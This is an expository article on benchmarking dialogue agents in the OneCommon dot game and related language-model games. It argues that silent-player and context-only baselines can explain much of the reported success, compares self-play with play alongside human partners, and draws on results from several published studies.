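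−Σ *p*(y) log₂ *q*(y) = H(*p*) + D(*p* ‖ *q*)

where H is the entropy, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect context-only predictor, and D is an extra penalty for assigning the wrong probabilities. In the invented game with three dots, H is 1.35 bits. A model with no idea which dots people prefer would give each a probability of one third and have a loss of 1.58 bits. The other 0.23 bits come from not knowing the players' habits. If a researcher used this model as the baseline for a program trained on the corpus, the conversation would get credit for those 0.23 bits too.

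A prompt can supply some of the missing information. Sicilia and colleagues told the model in one forecasting prompt that this type of conversation ended in a personal attack about half the time. This gives the overall rate but not how it changes with context, which a trained baseline can learn.

Brown and colleagues' language model did much better on VSI-Bench without the videos after training on other questions from the benchmark. A researcher who tested the model only before this training would have missed much of the bias.

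A trained baseline can overstate how much a prompted model relies on shortcuts, because it may find patterns that the prompted model never uses. When Xu and Gao disrupted a cue in logs of AI agents, for example, models trained on the benchmark lost far more accuracy than general-purpose models did. A high score from a trained baseline therefore shows that a dataset is predictable, but a prompted model may still have reached its answers by reading the conversation.

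In a prompted test, the model may have encountered a public corpus such as OneCommon during its original training and could remember a game's outcome instead of predicting it. It may also refuse to guess without the conversation, and counting refusals as errors would make the context look less informative than it is.

A researcher could test a prompted model on OneCommon by describing the seven dots and asking which one the player picked, once with the conversation and once without. Including the same few solved games in both prompts would give the model some information about players' preferences. A separately trained context-only network would show how much more of the players' behaviour can be predicted from the dots.

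## Live play and the silent-player baseline

A program can play new games instead of predicting the outcomes of old ones. In self-play, it plays with a copy of itself, and its score is the share of games the two copies win. Neither copy has to guess what an earlier player picked, so knowing that people like dark dots doesn't reveal the answer. But the copies have the same preferences, so they can win games even if their messages are useless.

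### Two players who say nothing

Suppose that two OneCommon players type nothing and each pick the darkest dot in their own window. If *k* of the seven dots in each window are shared, the two windows together contain 14 − *k* different dots. If the darkest of all these dots is shared, it is the darkest in both windows and both players pick it. If it is in only one window, that player picks it and the pair loses. Each dot is equally likely to be the darkest, so

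P(win) = *k* / (14 − *k*)

This gives 40% with four shared dots, 56% with five and 75% with six. Two players who picked at random would both choose a given shared dot 1/49 of the time, so with *k* shared dots they would win only *k*/49 of their games, or 8% to 12%.

The formula assumes that the dots' shades are independent of each other and of their positions, and that no two dots have the same shade. OneCommon's random sampling makes independence a reasonable assumption, and occasional ties would change the rates only slightly. The OneCommon papers do not report a silent baseline, so these rates are calculated, not measured from recorded games.

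Always picking the palest or the largest dot would work equally well. A silent player might do even better by picking a dot near the middle of the window, since those dots are more likely to be shared.

A second calculation helps interpret the higher scores. Suppose one player picks a dot without checking whether the partner can see it, then describes it perfectly. The partner finds it whenever it is in view, so the pair wins *k*/7 of its games.

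The table compares these calculated rates with published self-play results, as percentages of games won:

| Players | 4 shared dots | 5 shared dots | 6 shared dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, random picks (calculated) | 8.2 | 10.2 | 12.2 |
| Silent, darkest dot (calculated) | 40.0 | 55.6 | 75.0 |
| One perfect description, no checking (calculated) | 57.1 | 71.4 | 85.7 |
| 2020 network, no reference training | 42.07 | 57.37 | 77.00 |
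| 2020 network, with reference training | 45.78 | 61.95 | 80.01 |
| 2021 system, dots scored separately, no memory | 42.3 | 57.0 | 75.4 |
| 2021 system, without message checking | 58.5 | 71.6 | 86.8 |
| 2021 system, complete | 62.4 | 74.7 | 90.9 |
| People | 65.8 | 77.0 | 87.0 |

The 2020 results come from Udagawa and Aizawa, who trained one version of their network to identify which dots each phrase referred to and another without that training. The 2021 results come from *Reference-Centric Models for Grounded Collaborative Dialogue*.

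The 2020 network without reference training beat the silent rule by about two points at each level. Each run used 1,000 boards per level, which gives a standard error of around 1.5 points, so the lead could be mostly chance. If the baseline is random picking instead, the same network seems to gain 34 points from talking when four dots are shared.

### Matching a rate is not using a rule

The similar scores do not prove that the network was picking the darkest dot, because two pairs can win equally often on different boards. In the sequel with moving dots, Udagawa and Aizawa also tested versions of their program that lacked some information. Without the dots' shades, it won 36.3%, 54.6% and 72.9% of first rounds in self-play. These scores are fairly close to the silent rates, but a program without shades cannot have been picking the darkest dot on purpose. It may have tended to pick large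 dots, or communicated with moderate success. At every level, the 2021 system without message checking came within about 1.5 points of the rate for one perfect description, but that is no reason to think its descriptions were perfect.

A researcher with records of the self-play games could test the explanation by separating the boards where the darkest dot was shared from the rest. A pair that relied only on darkness would win every game on the shared-dot boards and none on the others, while a pair that relied on conversation should also win many games on the others.

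Removing the first group from the benchmark would not solve the problem, though. Size is independent of shade, so silent players who picked the largest dot would still win 40% of the remaining games with four shared dots.

The comparison is most informative with four shared dots, where people beat the silent rule by 26 points. With six, they beat it by 12, and perfect players could beat it by at most 25.

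Silence is an even better strategy in some later rounds of the moving-dot game. If the dot from the last successful round is still in both windows, the two players will always win by picking it again. Udagawa and Aizawa's main program won 99.4% to 99.7% of these rounds in self-play, slightly more than people did, but it could have done so without any dialogue.

When the old dot had left at least one window, the program won 48.5%, 64.6% and 81.5% of rounds, depending on the number of shared dots. This was hardly better than its 46.8%, 63.8% and 80.2% in the first round. People improved from 73.4% to 81.7% with four shared dots, probably because they could use what they had already established to find a new dot.

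### Playing with people

A human partner lacks the built-in agreement that a program has with a copy of itself. *Reference-Centric Models for Grounded Collaborative Dialogue* was the first OneCommon study to test programs with human partners. The researchers collected 718 games on 100 boards with four shared dots, randomly pairing each worker with the new system, an improved version of the 2020 network or another worker. The new system won about 50% more often than the older network, but both did worse with people than in self-play.

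In one lost game, for example, the older network described a large light dot that its human partner could not see. The partner instead offered a dark grey dot, giving its position by the numbers on a clock face. The network answered "yes", agreed when the person suggested picking that dot, and then picked a different one. A copy of the network would probably never have described a position this way, so self-play would not have tested whether the network could interpret such a description.

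Copies can also interpret each other's mistaken descriptions as intended. If a program regularly calls medium grey dots "black", its copy may interpret the word the same way, while a person would look for a darker dot. Udagawa and Aizawa often found that the program could not correctly interpret even its own self-play messages. In one game, a copy proposed "the large black dot", but its own component for interpreting phrases did not match those words to any dot.

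Message checking has a similar weakness. Before sending a message, the 2021 system considers up to 100 wordings for each set of dots it might mention and strongly favours the one that best lets its own interpreter identify the intended dots. With four shared dots, this raised its self-play score from 58.5% to 62.4%. But its self-play partner has the same interpreter, so the check predicts that partner's reactions better than a person's.

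The drop from self-play to live play was especially large in the moving-dot game. Udagawa and Aizawa's program won 44.5% of first rounds with people, compared with an average of about 64% in self-play if the three levels are weighted equally. Pairs of people won 80.5%. Two silent players following the darkest-dot rule would average about 57%, but that baseline is fair only for self-play, because a human partner has not agreed to follow the rule.

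Removing information about the dots' movements slightly improved the program's first-round scores with a copy of itself but lowered its score with people from 44.5% to 37.0%. The drop could be due to chance if each version played about 200 games with people, as the paper seems to indicate. Udagawa and Aizawa concluded that a program must succeed in self-play to communicate at a human level, but that this is not enough, because the program may be able to coordinate only with itself.

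Human scores also depend on which people take part. The original OneCommon players received individual advice, but the 2021 study gave its workers none because other researchers would have found it hard to repeat. Its human pairs won less often than the original players. The system's overall success rate was comparable to theirs, but workers who did well with other people were substantially less successful with the system, so the similar rates partly reflect the weaker players in the sample.

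### A program that asks better questions

Chiu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Planning and Code Generation for Grounded Dialogue*, built a more successful player by separating language from planning. Their program uses GPT-4 to translate each message from the partner into short pieces of computer code. For "a small grey one below it", the code checks every dot's size, shade and position. The program then updates the probability that each possible set of its dots is shared, and chooses its next question to maximise

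H(*z*) − E[H(*z* | answer)]

where *z* is the set of shared dots, H is the program's uncertainty about it and E is the average over the answers the partner might give. Asking again about dots that the partner has already ruled out would score zero. The program picks a dot once it estimates that its chance of winning is above 80%.

The researchers compared it with the 2021 system on boards with four shared dots. They also tried GPT-4 by itself in self-play, with two complete human games as examples in its prompt:

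| Player | With a copy (%) | With people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New program | 84.0 | 68.8 |
| 2021 system | 63.5 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4 with two examples | 19.0 | not tested |
| People | – | 67.6 |

The new program's 84.0% is more than twice the silent rate and 27 points above the rate for one perfect description. This is good evidence that its copies exchanged useful information, although they wrote all their messages from three templates. In a separate test, the program recovered the intended meaning of such messages 86.7% of the time. People write much more varied messages, which probably explains part of the 15-point drop when the program played with people.

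The 68.8% with people comes from 96 games, and the human comparison from only 74, so a difference of several points in either direction would not be surprising. As in the 2021 study, skilled workers did better with each other than with the program. People wrote about 7 words per message to the program and 15 to each other, perhaps because the program's questions often needed only a yes or no.

GPT-4's 19.0% is well below the 40% that two silent players could achieve by comparing shades. Its copies averaged more than nine turns per game, twice as many as people. Chiu and colleagues think the copies failed because they were too agreeable and settled on a dot without properly checking it. The result shows that a long, cooperative-looking conversation can accomplish less than a simple rule with no conversation. It does not show that silence would have helped GPT-4, which might not have thought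 of the darkest-dot rule. GPT-4 is also now an old model.

Neither this study nor the earlier self-play studies of OneCommon included a no-talk control. One would be easy to add for a language model. A researcher could describe each window to a separate copy of the model, explain that the copies cannot talk, and ask each to pick the dot that the other is most likely to pick. Their score would be that model's own silent baseline, which could be above or below 40%.

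### Game benchmarks for language models

Researchers now test language models more often on collections of games than on single games. In clembench, a program called the Game Master gives each copy of a model the rules, passes messages between the copies and checks that they follow the rules. The version that Schlangen and colleagues described in 2025 had 817 rounds of 14 text games and 560 rounds of five games with pictures. On four of the text games, people averaged 86.93 points out of 100, compared with 82.23 for o3-mini, the best model on the leaderboard at the time.

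*Systematic Evaluation of Chat-Optimized Language Models as Conversational Agents*, the clembench paper by Schlangen and colleagues, does not describe a control in which players don't talk, and some of the games it lists hardly need one. In Taboo, a guesser with no clues would have to pick the right word from the whole vocabulary. But in MatchIt, two players talk to find out whether they have the same picture. If half the pairs of pictures were identical, two silent players who always answered "different" would be right half the time.

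The pair of Wordle games comes closest to a control. In one, the model guesses a hidden word using only feedback on its earlier guesses, and in the other it also receives a verbal clue. The difference between its scores estimates how much the clue helps.

Momentè, Suglia and colleagues found in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* that interactive games distinguish stronger models from weaker ones better than standard benchmarks do. This is a good reason to use games to rank models, but it doesn't establish that the differences come from communication, because a model that compares shades more accurately would also win more games without communicating.

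In PhotoBook, two players work out which photographs they share. Random guesses would earn an average of 9 points in the shortened game that Imai and colleagues used, so GPT-4.1's score of 15.02 was only about 6 points above chance. Pairs of GPT-4.1 used about 800 words in 15 turns, while people used 338 words in 74 turns. How closely a model's descriptions matched the photographs did not predict how many points it scored.

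Imai and colleagues tested only pairs of models and had no silent condition. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) recommends testing models with people and measuring whether the partners become more efficient and settle on shared names for things. Pairs would be less able to do well through matching preferences alone, because silent partners might get faster with practice but could not develop shared names.

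Among recent tests, He and colleagues' experiments with Werewolves and similar games are an exception, because they replayed the games without discussion.

### Language models that coordinate in silence

A few studies test silent coordination for its own sake. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a game in which models must converge on a conspicuous option without communicating. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) studied such choices in more detail, testing more than 20 models on questions that about 50 people had answered in earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each person had been told either to pick any answer, to guess what another person would pick, or to try to match a partner.

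The researchers measured agreement with the coordination index, the probability that two players drawn at random gave the same answer:

CI = Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of players and *m*ⱼ is the number who chose answer *j*. For the 36 heads and 6 tails in Schelling's coin puzzle, the index is 0.75. Multiplying it by the number of possible answers makes questions of different lengths easier to compare. The result is 1.5 for the coin puzzle and would be about 1 if everyone chose at random.

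In the main comparison, seven open-weight models agreed more than people did when told to pick any answer. When the task was to match a partner, the models remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. The models often chose options that were central in some way, while people also used cultural associations. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant option raised their agreement to the human level or higher.

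The models' advantage on the "pick" instruction may come from their answers varying less than people's, rather than from social skill. People who are free to pick anything have no reason to agree, so their answers vary. Aharon and colleagues found that agreement was much higher among models from the same family because their answers vary less. Copies of one model are even more alike, so silent agreement is likely to inflate scores most in self-play.

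More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the options. A partner that did the same with a differently ordered list could choose something else. Two copies playing OneCommon could fail the same way if each picked the first dot in its own description, since a shared dot might not come first in both.

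Players can also divide goods without talking. In the Bargaining Table game, two players sit at different places on a 9 × 9 board with several valuable disks. Each silently decides who should get each disk. If they agree, the chosen player receives the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. An obvious solution is to give each disk to the nearer player.

Aharon and colleagues matched models with decisions that people had already made in this game. With ordinary instructions, GPT-oss-120B averaged 28.5 points and its human partners 32.0. The smaller GPT-oss-20B earned about the same for itself, but its partners averaged only 18.8. The larger model behaved much like a simple program that always gave each disk to the nearer player. In a negotiation benchmark that used the same board and let the players talk, a model could therefore reach many good deals by following the positions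 of the disks, whatever it said to its partner.
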